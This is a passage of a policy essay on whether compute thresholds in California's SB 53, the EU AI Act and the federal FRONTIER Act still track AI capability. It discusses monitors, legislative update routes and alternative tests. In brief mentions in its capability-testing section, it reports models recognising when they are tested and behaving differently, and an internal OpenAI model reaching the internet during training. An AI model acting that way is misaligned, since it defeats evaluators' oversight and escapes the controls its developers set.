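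Cloud companies could provide a partial check on rented chips. Ansari describes a proposal for them to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at a quarter of 10^26 operations would come after about 14 million H100-hours, if the chips ran at half their peak speed. This method would miss developers that own their chips and customers that divide the work among several providers. Electricity use is another possible check, but Ansari found no published study of how often it would wrongly flag other heavy computing as AI training.

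### A monitor for the American threshold

The first indicator in the table is the simplest to try. Every three months, the regulator lists the ten highest-scoring models on a capability index it chose in advance, finds out how much compute each one took to train, and counts those below 10^26 operations. If there are three or more, it starts a review.

A sensible time to start the monitor is January 2026, when SB 53 took effect and at least a few models were probably above the threshold of 10^26. When that figure first appeared in American policy in 2023, no known model had reached it. The monitor would have read ten out of ten, but only because the threshold was ahead of the technology.

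Suppose five of the ten models in 2026 are Claude models and outside analysts overestimate their compute by a factor of three. The figures below are invented, but they fit Anthropic's statement that most of its models that year took fewer than 10^26 operations.

| Model | Actual operations | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model A | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Claude model B | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
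| Claude model C | 8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Claude model D | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Claude model E | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Five models from other developers | 2 × 10^26 each | 2 × 10^26 each |
| **Number below 10^26** | **3** | **0** |

The monitor reaches its trigger with the actual figures but reads zero with the public estimates, so a regulator using the estimates would conclude that the threshold is working perfectly. Even if the estimates were too high by a factor of only 2.2, about the average error of Epoch AI's method, the monitor would read one. If estimates are too high by a factor b, the monitor misses every model whose actual compute is between 10^26 / b and 10^26. A regulator relying on such estimates would have had no warning until Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December, 11 months after the law took effect.

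Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, so anyone who uses those estimates to test whether compute still tracks capability is partly assuming that it does. The estimates are most wrong for an excellent model trained with little compute, which is the case the test is meant to detect. Better averaging would not fix this error.

Public estimates are sometimes low enough to show that a leading model falls below the threshold. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at about 6.5 × 10^25, so a monitor that still had it in the top ten would have counted at least one such model. But most of the leading models of 2026 had no public estimate, so the regulator would have had to decide how to count them. The monitor would not trigger if they were counted as above the threshold, and would stay triggered permanently if they were counted as below it.

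A better approach is to report a range. If two models are known to be below the threshold, three are known to be above it and five are unknown, the reading is "between two and seven". The regulator can then ask developers for their figures when the top of the range reaches the trigger of three, and start the full review when the bottom does. In early 2026 this would have led to a request for at most ten numbers. Whether a regulator can compel an answer depends on its legal powers, but even from a refusal it would learn which part of the monitor it could not rely on.

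### False alarms and missed alarms

A shared bias, as in the example above, mostly causes missed alarms. Random errors can also cause false alarms. Suppose all ten models really took 2 × 10^26 operations and the errors in the estimates are independent, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 2.2 of the truth. Each model then has a 19% chance of appearing below the threshold, and there is a 29% chance that three or more do. With new estimates every quarter, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a year.

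If five of the ten really took only 5 × 10^25 operations, a monitor with the same random errors and no bias would detect the problem 98% of the time. If all the estimates were also three times too high, it would detect the problem less than a fifth of the time. A bias that reduces false alarms can therefore make a monitor look more reliable while it misses most real problems.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than it seems. Analysts rarely revise an estimate without new information, so a figure that is wrong in March is probably still wrong in June. Waiting also uses up three months of the lead time.

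How many false alarms to accept depends on what an alarm sets in motion. If F is the cost of an unnecessary review and M is the cost of missing a real failure, a review is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds

F / (F + M).

If an unnecessary review costs $1 million and a year with a misdirected rule costs $20 million (both figures are invented), the regulator should start a review once the probability that the assumption has stopped holding reaches 1 in 21, or about 5%. Reviews would then often find nothing wrong, which is acceptable if they are short, but legislators may start ignoring them after several such results.

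Changing the rule should require much stronger evidence than starting a review, especially if the change is hard to undo. In 2002, the government raised the limit on supercomputers based on an industry prediction, without investigating first. Once exporters had shipped the faster machines, the government could not easily get them back. Mistakenly raising a training threshold has a similar effect if a developer publishes a model's weights while the higher threshold applies. Mistakenly lowering a threshold mainly costs companies money on paperwork, and the regulator can raise it again.

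### Companies' reasons to withhold or shape the data

Companies have a legitimate commercial reason to keep their training compute secret, but a regulator can make disclosure less harmful to them by asking for less detail. To run the monitor, it only needs to know whether each model's training compute is above 10^26, and it could ask in confidence. For early warning, it might ask which broad band each model falls in: below 10^25, 10^25 to 10^26, 10^26 to 10^27, or above 10^27. These bands would have been enough to find the three models in the example without revealing how Anthropic trained them.

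Companies can also influence which figures reach the public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered its most informative, and a month later chose to release other figures. Its explanation, that the evidence would help rivals, is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether it acted for that reason or to avoid criticism. Anthropic's statement about compute is more believable than most because it goes against the company's interest in lighter regulation. The industry's 2001 forecast about supercomputers deserved less trust because the companies that made it wanted to sell the machines.

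The direction of the bias also depends on the rule. A developer just above a threshold has a reason to count fewer operations. A chipmaker that wants looser export controls has a reason to stress how quickly Chinese competitors are catching up, while one asking for government support may gain more by stressing how far behind it is. Where possible, a regulator should compare figures from sources whose interests conflict, such as a developer's count of operations and its cloud provider's bill.

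Compute logs can be distorted in subtler ways. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside chips that the log doesn't cover and labeling capabilities research as something else. Both can happen without the leadership deliberately lying. If the published share of capabilities research becomes a target, managers will tend to classify doubtful cases in whichever way improves the figure.

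Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly in their disclosures that they are not doing these things. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with serious liability. A chief executive who faces penalties for a false statement has a strong reason to order an internal check of the figures before signing.

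Capability scores need similar protection. A developer can make a model look stronger than it is by training it for the tests in a well-known index. It can also keep its best model out of public testing. Independent evaluators can use private questions and change them regularly, but they also need access to unreleased models.

Counting incident reports can make the most careful companies look worse than the rest. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more problems than one that waits for complaints, so a rising number of reports may reflect better detection. The regulator should ask how each incident came to light and how much activity the company examined. Ten incidents in a million conversations reviewed is a lower rate than two in ten thousand.

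## What can the law do once an assumption has failed?

When monitoring shows that an assumption has failed, someone still needs the legal power to change the rule. The European Commission can amend its own compute threshold and can also apply the rules to a single model that falls below it. California officials can only advise the legislature, and a law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

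| Route | Who decides | What they must consider | Time to take effect | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technical progress, such as better algorithms | Three to six months after adoption | The old threshold stays |
| EU designation | Commission | Listed criteria, such as benchmarks and number of users | When the Commission notifies the provider | The model stays outside |
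| California's yearly recommendations | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides | Five factors listed in SB 53 | None until the legislature acts | The old definition stays |
| Ordinary California statute | Legislature and governor | Nothing prescribed | Usually the following January | The old definition stays |
| Agency regulation | An agency, if a statute lets it | Whatever the statute lists | From immediately to more than a year | Usually the old rule stays |
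| Expiry clause | Legislature, by renewing the rule or not | Nothing prescribed | A date fixed in advance | The rule ends |

### What the European Commission can do alone

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers the EU's legislators have given it. It first consults experts from the member states. Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Including drafting, six to nine months seems a reasonable guess for the whole process.

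The Commission's duty to update the threshold is weak because the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. In July 2026 the original threshold was still in place, despite pressure for an update. Meanwhile, the EU's legislators amended other parts of the Act in about eight months through the Digital Omnibus, although legislation is supposed to be the slower route.

Designation is the more flexible power. Under Article 52, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk tier regardless of its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Designation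 suits a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which Epoch AI estimates is just below the threshold, because such a small gap makes no real difference to what a model can do.

A provider can contest its status when it notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, by arguing that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission can reject the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed reasons. It can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, and normally has about two months to do so.

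Designation is less predictable for developers than a compute threshold. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, but not whether officials will find its benchmark scores worrying. The Commission also has to know about a model before it can designate it. Developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, so it depends on public estimates, the scientific panel and its own testing.

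### How SB 53 lost its update clause

California came close to giving an official a similar power in SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to approval by a new board. If the agency did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force.

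When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models and said adaptability was critical. The working group he then appointed agreed. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, advised policymakers to make sure they could both update the numbers in a threshold and replace the metric.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 followed that advice. From 2027 the Attorney General could have redefined a "large developer" each year by regulation, using capabilities or money instead of compute. The draft limited any new definition to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would instead have sent the legislature a report with a proposal.

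In a letter reproduced in the July committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to giving an official without technical expertise "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who must comply. They also pointed out a weakness in the drafting. The committee's analysis described a duty to update the definition, but the clause provided only that the Attorney General "may" do so, and it did not require anyone to review the evidence every year. The groups suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more. They also predicted, 17 months before Anthropic's disclosure, that a threshold based only on operations could quickly become obsolete.

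By September, lawmakers had replaced the clause with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The analysis gives no separate reason for this change, but the change closely matches the trade groups' complaint. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. The trade groups still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further, and they still objected to its focus on large developers.

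Another change on the September list may have mattered more, because it excluded every model below the 10^26 threshold. The July draft used the threshold to determine which companies were covered, and a covered company's safety protocol then applied to its foundation models in general. The company could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it chose them. Under that draft, one Claude model above 10^26 would have brought the rest within reach of the law, unless Anthropic had publicly justified leaving them out. The enacted wording instead excluded most of the Claude models of 2026 from the start. An Attorney General with the power to change the threshold could have fixed this, but that power would have been less necessary under the July draft.

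The enacted Act also drops the duty to warn the legislature about smaller or trailing developers. It contains only a finding that these developers may become dangerous, and makes no official responsible for saying when they have.

### Recommendations without a power to amend

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, lists what it must take into account:

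- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result

Compute does well on the third and fourth of these and badly on the last. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the Act's purposes. If Congress adopted a weak definition without overriding the state laws, California's own review could still move the state's definition closer to the federal one.

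People differ on which error the review clause guards against. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, says it protects against covering too many developers as computing gets cheaper. The committee's analysts were concerned that efficient training would let dangerous models fall below the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from a think tank that usually favours less regulation, argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

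The statute directs the department to target models "at the frontier". That wording should lead it to recommend covering the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, but it gives much less support for covering a model that only matches last year's best, even if the new model is just as dangerous.

For its first report, the department said it would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026. METR's findings about Anthropic came out in November and Anthropic's statement about compute in December, so no comment received in time could have cited either. The department may still consider them itself, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but it would have had less than four weeks to review the December figures.

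### How far a threshold drifts during a revision

A recommendation delivered in January 2027 can become a bill that year. According to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and supports stronger state rules, the new law would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. That is 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the higher rate discussed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 15 (6^1.5) over 18 months. If it improves threefold a year, the factor is about 5. The delays below are assumed typical values for each route.

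| Route | Assumed delay | Drift at threefold a year | Drift at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating one model | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| EU delegated act | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| California agency regulation | 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| California statute, counted from the close of evidence | 18 months | 5.2 | 15 |
| The same, if the bill fails once and passes a year later | 30 months | 16 | 88 |

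Suppose lawmakers find that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and cautiously decide to cut the threshold to 10^25. If the capability takes only about 7 × 10^24 operations when the law takes effect eighteen months later, a model can have that capability and still fall below the new threshold.

Lawmakers could set a threshold low enough to last longer. To cover the same capability for three years after an 18-month revision, at the sixfold annual rate, they would have to divide 10^26 by 6^4.5, which gives about 3 × 10^22. But a threshold that low would cover hundreds of models a year, most of which raise no concern, and any single number will before long either cover too many models or miss capable ones.

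A statute could also lower the threshold automatically each year. SB 1047 would have made a similar annual adjustment to its dollar amounts for inflation, but algorithmic efficiency has no official index as inflation does. If the law assumed a threefold annual gain in efficiency and the real gain was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years, whereas a fixed threshold would be 216 times too high. Lowering the threshold would also cover more and more cheap models, so this approach suits a law whose duties are light.

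California can legislate faster than is assumed in the table, and Wiblin describes two ways to do it. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though he expects the two-thirds requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass. Laws passed in a special session need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends. However, the governor has to call the session, and would do so only if he or she thought the matter was urgent.

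New York amended its RAISE Act in about three months, but only because Governor Hochul had made the changes a condition of signing it. This was the quickest revision of an American frontier AI law so far, and it narrowed the law by removing distilled models from its coverage.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that such rules burden smaller firms and amount to regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors.

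We can test the complaint about smaller firms against Epoch AI's list of 12 developers with models above 10^25. Three of them, Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai, probably had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025, so California's existing revenue test would keep them out of the heaviest tier. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have probably already passed 10^26. If so, the change would add at most five developers, all large: Aramco, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and Huawei. The law could reach the two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Huawei, only if they did business in California. Each of the five would pay less than 1% of its sales at the hypothetical compliance cost used earlier, $5 million a year.

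Sacks's objection is stronger if the law drops the revenue test or if smaller developers' duties grow. Computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million at the rental price assumed earlier, which many start-ups can afford. Compliance costs of $5 million would add nearly half to that, but only about 5% to the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations. The burden on smaller frontier developers is currently slight. Their transparency reports need only include items such as the release date, the languages a model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must also report critical safety incidents.

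Sam McCandlish responds to the concern about regulatory capture by arguing that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains good models with unusually little compute. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose a threshold that mainly covers its own products. This argument is good but incomplete. In its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a duty adds little burden for a company that already performs it, but could add much more for a rival with no safety staff. Anthropic also argued in favour of the law that, without it, companies that spend on safety might cut back to compete. Whether one calls this regulatory capture or a level playing field depends mostly on whether the duties are worth having.

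The trade groups that opposed SB 53 made nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They argued that a law aimed at large companies would miss small developers, which can also build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The working group shared some of this concern in its report. It also warned that tests of company size could cover established firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, a description that fits Aramco fairly well.

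I don't expect either objection to decide the matter, because the proposal has a more ordinary weakness, which is that it would soon be out of date. At the sixfold rate, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress, less than the 19 months between the close of the department's evidence and January 2028. The cut would last longer at the threefold rate. Lowering the threshold would bring most of 2026's leading models back under the law, which has some value, but the legislature would have to start on the next revision almost at once.

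### What California's advisers proposed in November

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, proposes much more than adjusting a definition. The Governor announced its main proposals on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards in place of the companies' own and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It would also have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

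None of the proposals in that announcement changes the 10^26 threshold. Accounts differ on who would have to comply. The governor's office refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow", while Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier company. If the new duties use the existing definitions, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could be exempt from much stronger rules, as it is from today's.

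Two of the recommendations would help indirectly. Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. If the figures were detailed enough, officials could use them to check whether leading models still take more than 10^26 operations. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed evaluators would also give the state their unredacted findings. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, saw only what the company left in. CalMatters reports that the state might assign evaluators to companies itself, so that they would not depend on a company's goodwill for their next contract.

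These are recommendations, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on the recommendations. But as Wiblin noted, Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report, though he named the standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown power.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published its own study of how to implement SB 53 eight days before the governor's announcement. In it, Ziosi and 12 colleagues, led by Scott Singer, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a partial solution because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. They say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

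That is a fair defence of starting with a modest law, but the argument is weaker when the law's scope needs correcting, because the evidence comes from developers and models the law already covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the study who helped lead the 2025 working group, has since joined Anthropic, and co-author Michael Chen now works for the state office that receives incident reports. Their experience on several sides of the subject is useful, but their affiliations are also relevant to judging the study.

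### Regulations and expiry dates

Agencies make rules at very different speeds. Executive Order 14110 set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. The department took more than ten months to propose a rule, which kept the same figure, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. But it put its November 2026 chip rule into force before the public had commented on it, because American law exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure.

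Ordinary California regulations are slower. The state's privacy agency, for example, opened formal rulemaking on automated decisions in November 2024, and the rules took effect in January 2026. Under the July draft of SB 53, the Attorney General might have needed about a year to adopt a regulation. That is faster than passing a statute, but by less than supporters of the rulemaking power might have hoped.

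The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several tests of a company's size, one of which is 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". The power to adjust the figure by regulation would matter more here than in an ordinary law, because California's legislature generally can't amend a measure that voters have passed unless the measure allows it.

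All of these arrangements leave the old rule in place when officials do nothing. Under an expiry clause, by contrast, the rule ends unless legislators renew it. SB 53 has no expiry date. In Europe, the Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The history of American export controls shows the risk of letting a law expire in order to force a review. The Export Administration Act, the main law behind the controls, expired in August 2001, and Congress did not pass a lasting replacement until 2018. Presidents kept the controls going for those 17 years with emergency powers meant for other purposes. The expiry left the controls on a weaker legal footing without forcing anyone to reconsider whether they still worked. The result could be worse for a state's frontier AI law, because a state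 has no comparable emergency statute to fall back on, and companies that dislike the law would only have to prevent agreement on renewing it.

A legislature could instead let only the 10^26 threshold expire. The duties would continue, but if lawmakers had not confirmed or changed the threshold by a set date, the Department of Technology's latest recommendation would replace it. Opponents of an update would then have to win a vote to stop it.

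### Speed, predictability and discretion

Developers have a reasonable claim to know the rules before they commit months of computing time. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26, and an agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through. The change is a nuisance if the company only has to publish a transparency report, but the company could lose a year's work if it can't release the model without passing an independent test. Quick changes are therefore easier to defend in a disclosure law like SB 53 than in the stricter system that California's advisers now propose. Applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after it takes effect would help, though developers could then rush to start runs before that date.

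Officials can also abuse a power or use it badly. President Bush raised the supercomputer limit in 2002 relying on the industry's claims, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos rested on disputed legal authority. Under the July draft of SB 53, the Attorney General would have defined who had to comply and also been the only official who could sue them. This combination of powers is a better argument against the clause than the Attorney General's lack of expertise, since the replacement agency mainly oversees the state's computer projects.

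The emergency shutdown proposal contains several safeguards that could also apply to a power to amend. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. California is considering this proposal even though it refused in 2025 to let an official change a definition.

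When a change can wait a few months, the most useful safeguard is probably a period in which legislators can object. Congress used one for supercomputers. It required 180 days' notice, later reduced to 60, before a president could raise the level above which exporters had to report planned sales. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. California could let a body other than the Attorney General move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26, provided the body published its reasons and the legislature had 90 days to object. At the sixfold rate, a body that tried to keep covering the same capability would reach the bottom of that range in about 15 months, and would then have to ask the legislature for permission to go lower.

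## Would other legal tests rest on safer assumptions?

Every alternative to a compute threshold depends on some assumption that could fail, but the alternatives would fail in different circumstances. A test of company spending would still cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained its models, and a test of hacking ability could identify a dangerous model from a firm with almost no money. Using several tests would therefore give better protection than replacing the 10^26 threshold with a single new one, as long as the law covers any model or company that meets at least one of them.

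### Company size and research spending

An entity-based rule regulates a company because of its size or spending, rather than regulating a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that a law could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or on computing power passes a set amount. American law already treats banks and insurers in much this way, because their risky products change quickly.

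Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. A modern AI system often joins several models to other software, and its abilities depend on that software and on inference compute as well as on training. Any criterion that describes one model will therefore miss part of the system, and it will also go out of date. Some dangers don't involve a model's properties at all, such as an insider sabotaging a company's safety systems or a rival stealing its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main job of a frontier law, for now, is to help officials and the public find out how large the risks are, and they expect a law to do this best if it covers the whole company.

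An entity-based rule assumes that the danger comes from large firms, and does not need compute to track capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. The assumption is reasonable for the firms that reach a new capability first, but poor for the followers who can match it cheaply a few years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and their uses still have a place, so their proposal doesn't have to cover these followers by itself.

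### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The closest bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In a statement from Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to research and development spending, which he said would spare start-ups.

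The bill keeps the compute threshold, however. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. (The text prints this as "10✖26", which is 260 if you read it literally.) Two further tiers then depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Added duties |
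|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a government-licensed organisation |

Compute still determines whether a company has any duties under the Act, and money determines only how heavy they are. The Act would not cover a company that trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it spent $50 billion. The safety framework also has to cover only "each frontier model", so most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside it even if Anthropic were a very large developer. These rules differ greatly from what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

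The spending test improves on California's revenue test in some ways. It counts spending funded by investors, and it is recalculated on the first day of every month, using the previous 36 months. A company that crosses the threshold in March 2027 would qualify in April instead of the following January. But a developer must pass both financial tests to count as large, so Safe Superintelligence would stay out of the upper tiers however much it spent, as long as it had nothing to sell.

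Spending is also harder to define than revenue. The bill counts development costs however a company's accountants treat them, which closes one loophole, but it does not specify how to divide the cost of a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. A start-up that trained on an investor's chips free of charge might record very little spending, and the investor's spending would not count unless the investor controlled the start-up. The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake, since it mentions only control "through an intermediary" and so leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

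A more serious problem is that officials could only raise the thresholds, even though the bill directs them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. At the sixfold yearly rate discussed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in that time.

The bill's duties are better drafted than its trigger. It would fill two of the gaps in SB 53 by treating theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over the model as critical safety incidents, even if nobody got hurt. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging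 Face under these definitions, but only if the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test applies the law to any model that can do certain things, such as write a working exploit for an unknown software flaw. The law applies whether the developer used a lot of compute, found a better method or copied another model's answers. This makes a capability test the most direct of the alternatives. It works only if testers can get the model to show what it can do, the test still includes tasks that the best models fail, and someone runs it before the model does any harm.

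Drawing out a model's abilities is difficult, and a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as experiments with larger token budgets by Britain's AISI showed. Results also depend on how much access testers have. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that AISI had only shallow access to that model, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down its safety filters. Users have far more time than testers and can try techniques invented after the model's release. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects this to get worse. A model that behaves differently when tested could pass a test it should fail.

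Tests also become less precise when models can solve their hardest tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks a model can complete. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could establish only that the figure for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, METR could not have told a court whether either model exceeded it.

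A test before release can come too late, because models can do damage before they are finished. On 20 September 2026 an internal OpenAI model got onto the internet during its training because of a fault in the company's network filters, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later. Developers could test a model at intervals during training, but a law would have to require that, and a test at one checkpoint may reveal little about the model a month later.

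Capability tests may also cover too much. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour neat tasks with answers that a program can check, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. This is a good reason not to use such tests to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about hacking, because success there is easy to check and OpenAI's agents have already broken into a real company.

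### The secret test under Executive Order 14409

The only capability test now in official use in the United States is a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

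A participating developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Under the order's terms, this cannot be read as a mandatory licence. In practice, participation may be less voluntary than that suggests, given what happened to Fable 5 in June.

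A developer can't train a model to do well or badly on secret test questions, but secrecy also keeps the developer from knowing whether the rule will apply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the approach that export controls have long taken to encryption. Under those controls, the government published the key lengths that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of ability that matter and the standard of evidence, and keep only the test secret. De Mooy also wants models to be released after review unless the government invokes a specific legal power to prevent it.

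The choice of cyber test can change which models a rule covers. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Mythos Preview, with safeguards off, produced a full working exploit for 71% of its targets in the Firefox browser, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 9%. On another test, CyberGym, Mythos scored 83 and Opus scored 79. A threshold of 75 on CyberGym would therefore cover both models, while a threshold of 50% on the Firefox test would cover only Mythos. Nobody outside the government knows which kind of test the classified benchmark resembles.

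A different bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy programme that would test models before release, but only those from developers whose systems cross a compute threshold. The programme would therefore miss capable models from developers whose systems all fall below the threshold.

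### Pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would base common limits partly on the measure that researchers themselves watch during training. Pretraining loss is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^loss, the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's uncertainty about each token is about the same as in a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

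In the post, published by OpenAI, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better method, as well as when the developer buys more chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called loss a natural measure to build limits around. Loss can be measured before a model has any of the later training that turns it into a product, and it still works when older tests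 have become too easy.

Its main weakness is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In his reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to it as the basis for a limit. He compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家 reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
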